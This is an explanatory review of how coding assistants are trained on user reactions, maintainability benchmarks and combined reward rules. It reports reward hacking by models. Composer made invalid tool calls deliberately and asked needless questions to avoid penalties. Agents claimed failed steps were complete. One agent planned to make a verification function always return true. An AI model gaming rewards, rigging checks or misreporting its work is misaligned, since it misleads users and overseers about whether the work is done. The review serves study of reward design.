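The effects on users' reactions are small. If users had kept 80% of edits before, a relative increase of 2.28% would raise that to 81.8%. Jackson and colleagues give no error margins, but a company with as many users as Cursor can probably measure differences this small.

It is less clear that the code improved. Users who wait 10% less may complain less about the same code, and users would keep more edits if the model attempted only safe ones. Both reaction measures are also close to what the training presumably rewards, so they aren't an independent check.

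### Two ways to avoid a bad reaction

Composer learned to exploit the reward in at least two ways. One involved the tools it calls to do things like read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded every example with an invalid tool call, so Composer began making invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, which let it avoid a negative reward.

A discarded example can't get a positive reward either, but the model can still start making invalid calls more often. Suppose that on a very hard task it makes an invalid call 2% of the time and otherwise tries and fails. If each update makes the failed attempts 10% less likely relative to the invalid calls, invalid calls will make up 14% of its responses after 20 updates. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

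Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Suppose the reward is 1 for an accepted edit, −1 for a rejected edit and 0 for a question. An edit with a 30% chance of acceptance then has an average reward of −0.4, so asking a question gets a higher reward even if the request is clear.

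Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous. But the reward function never penalized further questions, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. The team noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilize the share.

How often a coding model should ask questions or object depends on what the user wants. AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), an account of a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson, describes tests of when a model should do either and when it should trust a user who has confirmed a decision.

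Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users complain when they can't get their work done, and Cursor can treat their complaints as bug reports. Complaints help with failures that users notice, such as when the model responds to a request with only another question. They help less when the model writes a function that duplicates one elsewhere in the project, because the user may never find out.

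### Separate rewards for style

Cursor also rewards coding style and communication directly. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding these rewards to reinforcement learning in simulated sessions, along with penalties for poor tool use, such as writing a to-do list and leaving its items unfinished.

The team watched for new behaviors during training and sometimes added a reward to counter one. For example, Composer started leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments. It also tended to stop using its other tools and do everything through the terminal.

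Tests ignore comments, so a test reward doesn't discourage the first habit, but developers have to read or delete the comments. The report doesn't explain how the habit arose. Writing out its reasoning may help the model get the code right, even when it does so in comments. If so, successful attempts would have contained more of these comments.

The length penalty may also have contributed. Composer 2 loses reward for effort according to

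penalty = ((1 + *kx*)^(1 − *q*) − 1) / (*k*(1 − *q*))

where *x* is a weighted total of the tokens, tool calls and turns in an attempt, and *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, the first 3 units of effort cost 2, the next 5 units cost another 2, and the next 7 another 2. An unnecessary step is therefore expensive on an easy task, where users notice the delay most, and cheaper on a long one. If *x* gives more weight to the model's private reasoning than to text it writes into files, moving the reasoning into comments would lower the penalty.

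Such side effects are a reason to keep checking a style reward after adding it. For example, a rule against long comments could teach a model to leave out useful comments too. Composer 2 also omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a step that can exaggerate small differences in behavior.

Cursor tests the quality of Composer's code and comments against written rubrics, but the report's main results measure task completion. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, and Composer 1.5 scored 44.2%. Composer 2 also had extensive further training on code before reinforcement learning, so the increase doesn't show what the style rewards contributed.

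### Correcting style where it goes wrong

A single reward for a whole attempt is a poor way to teach style, because an attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and one badly chosen name barely affects the reward.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a method that corrects the model at the point of the mistake. Suppose all function names in a project begin with a verb, and Composer calls a new function `fee_calc`. The training system takes that message and inserts a short hint about the convention. With the hint, the model gives names such as `calculate_fee` a higher probability. The system then trains the model to match these probabilities without the hint, for that message only. The reward for the whole attempt still applies.

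In Cursor's example, the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, and the hint lists the available tools. Cursor used the same method for coding style and for how Composer communicates.

This method depends on first finding the mistake and then giving a correct hint. Because the model is its own teacher, the method can teach only what the model can already do when reminded. It could teach a model to follow a naming convention consistently, but probably not to design a large program better than it knows how to.

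Developers' comments could work well as hints in this method. A comment such as "we already have a function for this" could be used almost unchanged, whereas turning it into a number would lose most of its content. Cursor doesn't say whether its hints come from users. It also doesn't report a comparison with and without the method, so the method's effect on style is unknown.

### What engineers complained about

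In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team describes 125,528 recorded sessions in which senior software engineers at its company used a coding assistant for their daily work. Half of the sessions ended within three rounds, where a round is one user message and the assistant's complete response.

A language model read each session and labeled every user reply as positive, negative or neutral towards the assistant's previous response. It had to cite the user's words as evidence and choose neutral when the reaction was unclear. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. When an assistant has done its job, users rarely praise it and instead ask for the next thing.

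Heule and Katz of Cursor consider a user moving on to the next feature a strong sign of success. Under the Qwen team's instructions, this counts as neutral unless the user also accepts the result or builds on it, because there is no evidence that the user looked at the code. Three quarters of replies are labeled neutral, so this choice could determine whether most of the data counts as approval.

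The labeling model also gave a reason for each negative reply:

| Reason | Share of complaints | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Execution error | 56.6% | The program crashes or a button is missing |
| Misunderstanding | 21.1% | The assistant changed the wrong button |
| Omission | 8.9% | A required time filter is missing |
| Overaction | 6.3% | The assistant changed colors that nobody mentioned |
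| Inefficiency | 4.9% | Half an hour passed without a response |
| Communication | 2.1% | The user can't copy the output |

These engineers mostly objected to code that didn't work or didn't do what they had asked. By contrast, about three quarters of the problems code reviewers find concern maintainability. This may be because developers have usually tested a patch before a reviewer reads it, whereas an assistant's user is often the first person to run the code. Tests could therefore detect many of the problems users complain about.

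The table may understate complaints about quality. Each complaint gets only one reason, and execution errors take priority, so a reply that objects to both a crash and messy code counts as an execution error. Maintainability has no category of its own, so some objections that a maintainer could have made in a review were given other labels. When one engineer asked why the assistant hadn't used a method written specifically for the purpose, the labeling model classed the complaint as overaction. When another objected that a fix would need extending for every new package, the model classed it as inefficiency.

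The labeling model judged 98.9% of users' evaluations to be reasonable. It read the conversations after the team removed lengthy tool output, and it didn't run the code. The figure therefore shows that few evaluations were obviously unfair, but not how many were correct.

### Three ways to learn from the replies

The Qwen team decided against training a reward model on the replies. It expected that such a model would capture users' varied intentions only roughly, and that a stronger coding model would learn to exploit the errors. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) uses a learned predictor for evaluation instead. It collects users' ratings of a coding assistant, trains a model to predict satisfaction, and combines the predictions with the real ratings.

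Instead, the team trained directly on the recorded responses and compared three methods.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate all of the assistant's responses equally, whatever the user thought of them. It served as the baseline.

Reweighted fine-tuning also imitates all the responses, but gives those that users liked a weight of 1.2, neutral ones 1.0 and disliked ones 0.8. The model therefore still learns from disliked responses, but less strongly. Ignoring them made the results worse. On average over three SWE-bench benchmarks, the model solved 41.8% of tasks when disliked responses had full weight, 44.4% at 0.8, 35.1% at 0.5 and 37.2% at zero. One possible reason is that a complaint about one mistake lowers the weight of the whole response, which may also contain many sensible searches, commands and edits. The uneven pattern suggests that chance also played some part.

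Span-KTO can push the model away from disliked responses. It calls a stretch of the assistant's work with the same label a span, and measures how far training has changed the probability of writing it:

*r* = ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the original model)

It then compares *r* with *z*, a running average of *r* over many spans. Training increases

- σ(*β*(*r* − *z*)) for a span the user liked
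- σ(*β*(*z* − *r*)) for a span the user disliked

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and *β* controls the strength of the effect. If *β* is 0.01 and *r* is 100 above *z*, a liked span has a value of 0.73 and a disliked one 0.27. Making a disliked span less likely raises its value. The model imitates neutral responses as before. Unlike methods that learn from a choice between two answers, Span-KTO needs only one response and a reaction to it, which is all that an ordinary session provides.

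Span-KTO did best on all five benchmarks the team used:

| Benchmark | Baseline | Reweighted | Span-KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, average of three versions | 41.8% | 44.4% | 47.8% |
| OctoBench, on following the instructions in a coding tool | 62.3% | 67.0% | 67.4% |

On Aone-bench, an internal software engineering benchmark, the score rose from 14.8% with the baseline to 28.1% with Span-KTO.

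The gains depend heavily on the settings. Raising *β* from 0.01 to 0.02 lowered the SWE-bench average to 43.8%, below the best result from reweighting. The team compared settings on the same SWE-bench benchmarks and reported each method's best saved version, so the gains on new tasks may be smaller.

SWE-bench scores measure whether a model completes tasks, so they aren't evidence that its code became easier to maintain. The team also had a language model rate the assistant's behavior on SWE-bench Verified from 0 to 4 in the six complaint categories. On tasks the model failed, ratings rose by 34.5% for efficiency and 26.5% for communication. On tasks it solved, no category improved by more than 6.8%. Some criteria concern maintainability, such as following a project's conventions and choosing simple solutions. But these are rated in the same categories as criteria about deleted files and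 wasted commands, so the ratings don't establish whether the code itself improved.

### Costs that arrive later

Users' reactions reveal some mistakes that tests can't catch and only the user knows about, such as changing the wrong button or rewriting a file the assistant should have left alone. Reactions also reflect preferences that vary between organizations. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations, trained on their own developers' sessions. Such a version could learn conventions that a reward averaged over all users would obscure.

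Acceptance is weak evidence of quality because many people accept code they haven't read. The Qwen team's labeling instructions give the example of a user who approves a function that calls itself forever, after looking only at its signature, the line that gives its name and inputs. The instructions class this approval as unreasonable and bar it from use as a good example. But the labeling model can apply that rule only if it spots the problem, and a confusing structure is harder to spot than a function that never stops.

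Even careful users react to an edit before they can tell how hard the code will be to maintain. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, while the problems caused by unclear code may appear months later. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) contrasts the enthusiasm of Cursor's users, some of whom report working several times faster, with concerns about the long-term effects of AI-written code. Both could be justified, since users notice the speed at once and would notice any long-term effects only later.

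When confusing code does cause a problem, the training system can penalize the wrong response. Suppose a user accepts the cryptic delivery-fee function because it works. Six months later, they ask the assistant to raise the express surcharge from 10 to 12. The assistant changes 15 to 17 in the function's list of fees but overlooks the 10, so orders with free delivery still pay the old surcharge. The user complains, and the training system penalizes the response with the incomplete change, while the response that introduced the confusing function keeps its original reward.

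Cursor can wait longer before computing the reward and check whether the code is still there, but this would help only partly. Code may survive because it is good, because nobody has needed to change it, or because it is so tangled that people avoid changing it.

Delay also conflicts with the need for fresh data. At one version every five hours, a judgment made six months after an edit would apply to a version of Composer that Cursor had replaced about 870 versions ago. Jackson and colleagues expect future assistants to work for hours between replies, which would let users judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That feedback would be clearer, but it would still arrive long before anyone has to maintain the code.

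## Testing maintainability by extending the code

Users react to code long before anyone has to maintain it, and even FrontierCode's rubrics assess only a single change. A benchmark can test maintainability sooner by including follow-up requests. An agent, a coding model that can edit files and run commands, writes a program and then extends it several times, and tests check every version. For example, a request to raise the express surcharge could separate the clear delivery-fee function from the cryptic one, though both pass the same tests today. The test results would then reflect maintainability without a reviewer's opinion.

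Extending code tests its maintainability only if later failures result from the structure of the earlier code. Failures could also happen because the later requests are harder or because the earlier code contains bugs.

### Growing specifications

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 36 problems with 196 stages in total. One problem asks for a program that searches source code. The first version handles exact text and simple patterns in Python files. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, patterns that match the structure of code, automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes every part of the first version to work only with Python has to rewrite much of it later.

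The agent starts each stage in a new session with only its own code and the new request. The requests specify inputs and outputs but no internal structure, and the agent never sees the tests.

Besides running tests, the researchers measured two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. Each function has a mass:

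mass = *CC* × √(lines of code)

*CC* is cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of branches in the function plus one. Erosion is the mass of all functions with a *CC* above 10, divided by the mass of all functions.

Suppose a program has one function with a *CC* of 20 and 100 lines (mass 200), and ten small functions with a mass of 20 each. The program's erosion is 200 / 400 = 0.50. A new feature needs ten more branches. If the agent adds them to the large function in 44 new lines, that function's mass grows to 30 × 12 = 360, and erosion rises to 0.64. If the agent writes two new functions instead, each with five branches and 25 lines, erosion falls to 0.43.

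As agents extended their code, erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The function handled seven settings with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, and the model never moved the repeated code into a helper function. No agent passed all the stages of any problem. GPT 5.5 did best, passing 14.8% of the stages. To pass a stage, an agent also had to pass the tests from earlier stages.

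### Comparison with human projects

Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python projects, sampling up to 30 commits from each:

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Rise in verbosity per stage or sampled commit | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Rise in erosion per stage or sampled commit | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |

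Only 18 of the 473 projects were more verbose than the agents' average. Part of this gap exists because the researchers designed the 137 patterns to catch waste typical of agents. That design doesn't explain the growth in verbosity, which came almost entirely from duplicated code.

The growth rates are harder to compare. An agent's program starts from nothing and may double in size in one stage, while a single commit to a large project barely changes its averages. But a project may have had hundreds of commits between two sampled ones, so human developers had more opportunity to let the code decline.

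### Quality instructions

The researchers also tried a prompt that asked for clean code, with no oversized functions, heavy nesting or needless checks. These are averages over all stages:

| Model | Erosion, plain prompt | Erosion, quality prompt | Stages passed, plain prompt | Stages passed, quality prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 10.7% | 9.2% |
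| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 14.8% | 9.2% |

Programs written with the prompt started out much better, but their quality generally declined at a similar rate. Only GPT 5.4's code was better at the end than at the beginning. One reason may be that from the second stage on, the prompt included an instruction to focus only on the new features, which discourages tidying up old code. That can't be the whole explanation, because quality also declined under another prompt with instructions to plan first and restructure the code at every stage.

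The table also gives reason to doubt that erosion measures how hard code is to extend. The quality prompt halved GPT 5.5's erosion, yet the model passed fewer stages. Across the benchmark, a program's erosion had almost no correlation with whether the agent passed the next stage (−0.02) and only a weak correlation with that stage's cost (0.17). The number of lines predicted both better (−0.21 and 0.50). Erosion may still matter to people, or over more stages than the three to eight in these problems, but this benchmark provides little evidence that it made the agents' next change harder.

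### Longer steps in Multi-step SWE

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested newer models on much larger requests. The benchmark has 69 tasks with 5 to 15 steps each, and the agent has two to four hours per step. Depending on the task, the agent adds features, follows a standard through successive versions, moves an old application to newer software, or speeds up one part of a library after another.

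In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for the programming language Lua, version 5.1, and then upgrades it release by release to 5.5. For each release, the grader rebuilds the interpreter from the agent's source code and runs tests, including Lua's official ones. A step earns 1 if every check passes and 0 otherwise. Most graders also retest earlier behavior. In the speed tasks, the output must stay correct and the speedup must exceed that of the benchmark's own solution. The agent continues after a failed step and can fix the code later.

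Each model attempted every task four times:

| Model | Attempts that passed every step | Steps passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 56.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% | 40.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.1% | 37.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.9% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6.5% | 35.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.0% | 24.4% |
| MiMo 2.6 Pro | 2.9% | 22.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.4% | 13.9% |

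Agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step but only 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. Differences in difficulty between tasks could produce a similar gap even if the code inherited from a failed step had no effect. Suppose agents pass each step of an easy task 80% of the time and each step of a hard task 10% of the time, whatever happened before. With equal numbers of both, they would pass 72% of the steps after a pass and 23% of those after a failure.

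Many of the failures probably had little to do with inherited code. About 65% of the attempts had already failed a step in the first fifth of the task, before much code had built up. In the speed tasks, 88.2% of the failed steps produced correct output but ran too slowly. Agents also stopped too soon, reporting in 52% of failed steps that the work was complete and mentioning no remaining problem.

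Another task covers 14 versions of the rules of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Of 36 attempts, 15 passed the first step, but only 3 passed the thirteenth and 6 the last. The final three versions introduce new cryptography and new kinds of transaction, so they may simply be harder. At least three attempts passed the last step after failing the one before, so failing one step doesn't always lead to failing the next.

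### The same task on clean code

An agent may fail a later request because the request is difficult or because the code it inherited is bad. Researchers can separate these causes by giving the agent the same request twice, once on its own code and once on a correct reference version. Zeng and colleagues leave this control to future work, but two earlier benchmarks include it.

*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen et al., 2026) tested 13 agents on 26 tasks of 5 to 15 rounds. Starting from reference code, the agents passed 52% to 57% of rounds 3 to 8, so the later rounds were not much harder. On their own code, they passed 46.7% of first rounds but only 21.3% of fifth rounds, even counting the best of four attempts.

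However, an attempt on the agent's own code ended at its first failure, and all later rounds counted as failed, so the score would fall from round to round even if the inherited code were perfect. Dividing each round's pass rate by the previous round's shows how often agents that reached a round passed it. The results were 78% for the second round, 74% for the third, 85% for the fourth and 93% for the fifth. These rates can't be compared with the 52% to 57%, because the agents that reached later rounds were the better ones on the easier tasks, and they had several attempts. But the rates don't suggest that an agent's own code becomes steadily harder to extend.

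Shen and colleagues also found that agents could solve 57% of the 21,234 failed rounds when they started from reference code. These rounds came from only 3,657 recorded runs, and a run ends at its first failure, so most of them must be rounds that the agent never reached.

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison fairer by letting agents continue after a failure. It uses 98 substantial changes from the histories of seven open-source projects. Agents scored over 80% when they made each change on the project's real code, but at most 38% when they built on their own earlier changes. Since the requests were the same, these agents did worse because they were building on their own work, not because the requests were harder.

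### Bugs and structure

Deng and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to bugs. The agents kept adding features at a fairly steady rate, but the old features they broke stayed broken, and errors accumulated. Partway through the sequence, they needed fewer actions per change than agents working on the real code, because they already knew the project. The number rose later, when they had to deal with the accumulated errors.

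Inherited bugs can greatly reduce an agent's success rate even when the request hasn't changed. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a request and another agent's attempt at it, which looked finished but failed hidden tests. On one set of tasks, success rates were 21 to 54 percentage points lower than when agents started without the earlier attempt. In most of the unsuccessful runs, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning, because the agents had trusted the existing work.

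A bug is a fault in correctness that better tests of the first version could catch, and code can be buggy or correct however tidy it is. A test of maintainability therefore has to start from programs that behave identically and differ only in structure.

In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) built six such pairs of projects. AI agents either made a clean project messy or cleaned up a messy one, and tests checked that the project's behavior stayed the same. In one pair, the analyzer SonarQube found 94 issues in the clean version and 2,825 in the messy one. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version.

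The agent passed equally often on the clean and the poorly structured versions of the code. On the clean versions, it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and went back to files it had already edited 34% less often. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells the code-analysis tool SonarQube, so the company would have had more to gain from a difference in pass rates. The agent made only one change to each copy, and small inefficiencies might add up over a long series of changes. But for a single change, pass or fail seems too coarse a measure to detect poor structure.

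### Easy for an agent, easy for a person

Poor structure may hinder people more than agents. In the experiments that Mäntylä and Lassenius cite, developers took 28% to 36% longer to change badly structured systems. Claude used 7% to 8% more tokens on badly structured code, but the systems and measures differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. An agent can search a whole project for duplicated code in seconds and reread long functions as needed, while a person has to remember where things are.

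*CodeHealth*, an established commercial measure of how easily people can maintain code, gives a score from 1 to 10 based on faults such as deep nesting and duplicated code. According to *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026), it matched people's judgments of maintainability better than the average human expert did. If agents also made more mistakes on code with low scores, this would suggest that the same faults cause problems for both people and agents.

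Evidence from real projects is less direct. Kadam cites a study of GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, which found a large but temporary increase in development speed and lasting increases in analyzer warnings and complexity. Worse code may have slowed the developers down again, or their initial enthusiasm may have worn off.

The benchmarks described here used only agents for the later changes. To test directly whether agents can stand in for developers, researchers could have both make the same later changes to the same programs and check whether the same programs slow both down. They could also collect maintainers' ratings of the first versions and check whether the ratings predict how long the later changes take.

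### Using later changes as a reward

Using later changes to the code as a reward is expensive and slow. If GRPO samples eight programs for a task and an agent then extends each one five times, the task requires 48 sessions instead of eight. At the $1.51 per stage that GPT 5.5 cost in SlopCodeBench, that is about $72 per task instead of $12. In Multi-step SWE, the time limits for a single attempt at a task add up to a median of 16 hours, and the first step could not be rewarded until the later ones were finished.

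It is also hard to tell which decision deserves the reward. If training treats the whole series as one attempt, GRPO gives every token in it the same advantage. The code search program might fail at the fifth stage because the agent hard-coded Python throughout the program at the first stage, or because it made a careless mistake at the fifth. In either case, the update would discourage both stages equally.

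A developer could instead have a separate, unchanging agent make the later changes, and use its average success to reward only the first program. This would reward the right stage, but not a particular decision within it. The reward would also be weak, since Trivedi and Schmitt found no difference in pass rates between clean and messy code. Token use did differ, but it varies so much between runs that they discarded the 9.7% of runs furthest from the typical value.

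The model could also learn to exploit such a reward. If it can guess the later requests, it may build those features in advance, which makes the first program needlessly complicated. If the same agent always makes the later changes, the model may learn to write code that suits only that agent. Varying the requests and the agents would make the reward harder to exploit.

So far, researchers seem to have used later changes only to evaluate models. Masud and colleagues describe rewards for individual steps within one attempt, such as feedback from compiler-checked edits. These rewards help assign credit, but they don't depend on what happens to the program afterwards. Shen and colleagues recommend training on series of requests that correct or contradict earlier ones, with repeated checks that old features still work. This would directly target the bugs that agents pass on to their own later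 work, though it might do little for the code's structure.

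## Ways of combining the two signals

None of the graders described so far measures both correctness and maintainability well, so anyone training a model for both has to combine signals. The rule for combining them matters most when the signals conflict.

Suppose a model writes four patches for one task. Patches A and B pass the tests, with quality scores of 0.9 and 0.3 out of 1. Patches C and D fail, also with scores of 0.9 and 0.3. The table shows each patch's reward under five rules, with its GRPO advantage in brackets.

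| Rule | A: passes, 0.9 | B: passes, 0.3 | C: fails, 0.9 | D: fails, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+1.00) | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−1.00) |
| Weighted sum | 0.95 (+1.41) | 0.65 (0) | 0.65 (0) | 0.35 (−1.41) |
| Quality counted only after passing | 0.9 (+1.63) | 0.3 (0) | 0 (−0.82) | 0 (−0.82) |
| Penalty subtracted from a pass | 0.95 (+1.33) | 0.65 (+0.60) | 0 (−0.97) | 0 (−0.97) |
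| All or nothing | 1 (+1.73) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.58) |

The weighted sum uses Robeyns and Aitchison's weights of 0.2 for format, 0.3 for tests and 0.5 for quality. All four patches have the right format. The penalty rule starts every patch that passes the tests at 1 and subtracts half the difference between 1 and its quality score. The all-or-nothing rule rewards only patches that pass the tests and have a quality score of at least 0.8.

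Every rule ranks A highest and D lowest, alone or in a tie. The rules differ in how they rank B, which is messy but works, and C, which is clean but broken.

### Trading quality against correctness

The weighted sum gives B and C the same reward, so GRPO treats them identically. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, concludes that GRPO can't distinguish answers whose rewards add up to the same sum, because its advantage depends only on the total.

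With these weights, a gain of 0.6 in quality makes up for failing every test. If B's quality were 0.2 instead of 0.3, the clean broken patch would earn more than the messy working one. If the test reward is either 0 or 1, swapping the two weights would prevent this, because no gain in quality could then outweigh a failure. But if the test reward is the share of tests passed, as in Robeyns and Aitchison's formula, a patch that fails one test in 50 loses only 0.01 even with the larger weight on tests, and a gain of 0.04 in quality would more than make up for that.

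A weighted sum also rewards tidiness when every patch fails. If a task is too hard for the model, all its patches get the same test reward, so the update only trains the model to write cleaner broken code. If quality counts only for patches that pass, the model learns nothing from these failed patches.

Under the penalty rule, broken code scores zero and messy working code still scores clearly higher. Cosine's *Training Against Slop* (2026) describes such a reward for the company's coding model, Lumen Outpost. The reward for a successful patch falls if the patch adds needless complexity, duplicates existing code, leaves unused code behind or departs from the project's conventions. Cosine grades each patch together with the surrounding project because the patch alone doesn't show whether it duplicates existing code. Lumen Outpost scored 5.6 points higher on the Slop-Bench benchmark than Kimi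 K2.6, the model it started from. Cosine doesn't compare it with a model trained without the penalties, so the gain could come partly from the rest of the training.

### A direct comparison, with speed as the quality

Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, compared several rules in otherwise similar training runs. Their measure of quality was speed relative to human solutions of the same programming-contest problem. These are the results for a 7B model on problems held back from training:

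| Reward | Correct | Correct and in the faster half of human solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 46.9% | 20.6% |
| Speed only | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness and speed as separate training tasks | 30.3% | 21.8% |
| Sum of correctness and speed | 35.8% | 25.4% |
| Extra reward for speed, only if correct | 47.6% | 29.8% |
| All or nothing: correct and fast | 46.2% | 31.3% |

Adding the two signals together lowered correctness by 11 points compared with using tests alone, because fast but wrong programs still received part of the reward. Counting speed only for correct programs avoided this loss and also produced more fast programs. Chambon and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured speed differently.

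The all-or-nothing rule did best on speed, but it rewards a slow, correct program no more than a broken one. On a 32B model, it lowered correctness to 55.7%, compared with 60.0% for tests alone. A reward that gave slow, correct programs partial credit kept correctness at 59.6%, and 36.3% of the programs were also in the faster half, compared with 39.6% under the all-or-nothing rule.

Jing and colleagues' speed reward also scored every correct program above every failed one, and their model solved more tasks than it did with tests alone. However, speed is easier to grade than maintainability. Timing measurements may be noisy, but a model can't improve them by adding a well-written comment.

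### Why changing the weights may do little

If a model neglects correctness, lowering the weight on quality may not help. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, found that this kind of adjustment often fails when one reward is much easier to earn than the other. They trained models on mathematical problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Staying within the limit was easier, and a small model learned to do so almost perfectly within about 100 updates, while its accuracy fell.

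On a larger model, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had almost no effect, and the model exceeded the length limit noticeably more often only at 0.25. Counting length only for correct answers worked better. With GRPO, this raised accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition from 50.2% to 53.3%, though it also raised the share of overlong answers from 2.1% to 29.2%. Once the reward for length depended on correctness, changing its weight had a steady, predictable effect.

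Rewarding code quality may cause the same problem, since adding a docstring is usually easier than finding a bug. This perhaps happened with the weakest of Robeyns and Aitchison's models.

Liu and colleagues also propose a change to GRPO that converts each reward into an advantage separately and then adds the advantages, so that answers with the same total reward can still receive different updates. It beat GRPO on most of their measures, but it doesn't guarantee a sensible ranking. In the four-patch example, the tests give patches A to D advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, and quality gives them +1, −1, +1 and −1. With weights of 0.3 for tests and 0.5 for quality, the totals are +0.8 for A, −0.2 for B, +0.2 for C and −0.8 for D. The method separates B from C, but it reinforces C, which is broken, and discourages B, which works.

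### When a trivial difference counts in full

Now suppose all four patches pass, two with a quality of 0.90 and two with 0.89. The mean is 0.895 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so GRPO gives the better pair an advantage of +1 and the other pair −1. If the qualities were 0.90 and 0.30, the advantages would be the same.

Lowering the weight on quality wouldn't help. When every patch passes, only quality differs between them, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels its weight. A weight of 0.01 would produce the same advantages as a weight of 0.5.

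GRPO software often computes the standard deviation slightly differently and adds a small constant to prevent division by zero. With the version in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026), the advantages would be ±0.85 for the trivial difference and ±0.87 for the large one, so they would still be nearly equal.

Cursor leaves out the division for this reason, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*. Chambon and colleagues also leave it out, because a single timing fluctuation could otherwise dominate a group. Without the division, the advantages in the example are ±0.005 for the trivial difference and ±0.3 for the large one.

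But small differences sometimes matter. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5B model to call tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Averaged over five runs, 76% of the model's answers had the right format with the division, compared with 0% without it. The format reward was probably too small to have much effect unless the division amplified it. A developer who drops the division therefore has to choose the scale of each reward more carefully.

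Another option is to grade quality in broad steps, ignoring small differences. When Chambon and colleagues counted speed only for correct programs, 29.8% of programs landed in the faster half with a fast-or-slow verdict, compared with 27.5% with a few speed grades and 24.3% with a continuous score. They suspect that the coarser grades filtered out noise in the timings. A single cutoff may work less well for maintainers' verdicts, because it would treat patches that are almost ready to merge like hopeless ones.

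### Separate rewards for separate behaviors

Cursor trained Composer 2 with separate rewards for coding style, communication and specific unwanted behaviors, instead of a single quality score. This makes it easier to respond to a new behavior, such as long reasoning in code comments, without changing how everything else is graded. If the training adds these rewards to the correctness reward, they can still outweigh it.

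Combined rewards can also affect one another. Liu and colleagues trained a 7B model on programming problems with rewards for passing tests and for keeping correct answers short. They then added a reward for programs that run without crashing. With the GRPO training algorithm, crashes and compilation errors became less common on all four sets of test problems, falling from 14.1% to 3.9% on one. The share of tests passed changed by less than three percentage points on each set, but more answers exceeded the length limit on three of the four. For example, a developer who adds a reward for shorter functions would need to check whether the model still writes useful comments.

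### When the tests are wrong or missing

Masud and colleagues, whose survey covers more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025, advise against weighted sums in which other scores can make up for failed tests. They recommend counting preferences only after the code runs correctly. Few of the surveyed systems do this, and fixed weights are common. One exception is *ReCode* (2025), which the survey includes in an earlier version called Posterior-GRPO. It trains a reward model to judge the reasoning behind a program, but counts that judgment only if the program passes its tests.

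The survey's advice depends on the tests being correct. Suppose C is a valid solution that the tests wrongly reject because they require a particular function name. Counting quality only after passing then gives C an advantage of −0.82, the same as the messy broken patch, instead of the +0.96 it would get with correct tests. The weighted sum does less damage here because it gives C an advantage of zero.

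Whether a weighted sum is worth its drawbacks depends on how often this happens. If a clean failing patch is valid with probability *p*, its expected quality is 0.9*p*, so it should score above B's 0.3 only if *p* is above one third. METR's maintainers found a valid patch for just one of 27 issues whose patches had failed the tests, which supports the survey's advice. But when Aggarwal and Hu loosened tests that two language models had judged unfair, 61% of the failing patches passed. Some of those patches may still be wrong, but the advice is much harder to defend for tasks like these. Repairing or removing such tasks would be better than weakening the test requirement everywhere.

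Weak tests can pass code that doesn't work. Kadam cites a training run in which an agent planned to make a verification function always return true. Such a one-line function is short and free of warnings, so it could pass the tests and also earn full marks for quality. Neither counting quality only after the tests pass nor penalizing messy code prevents this.

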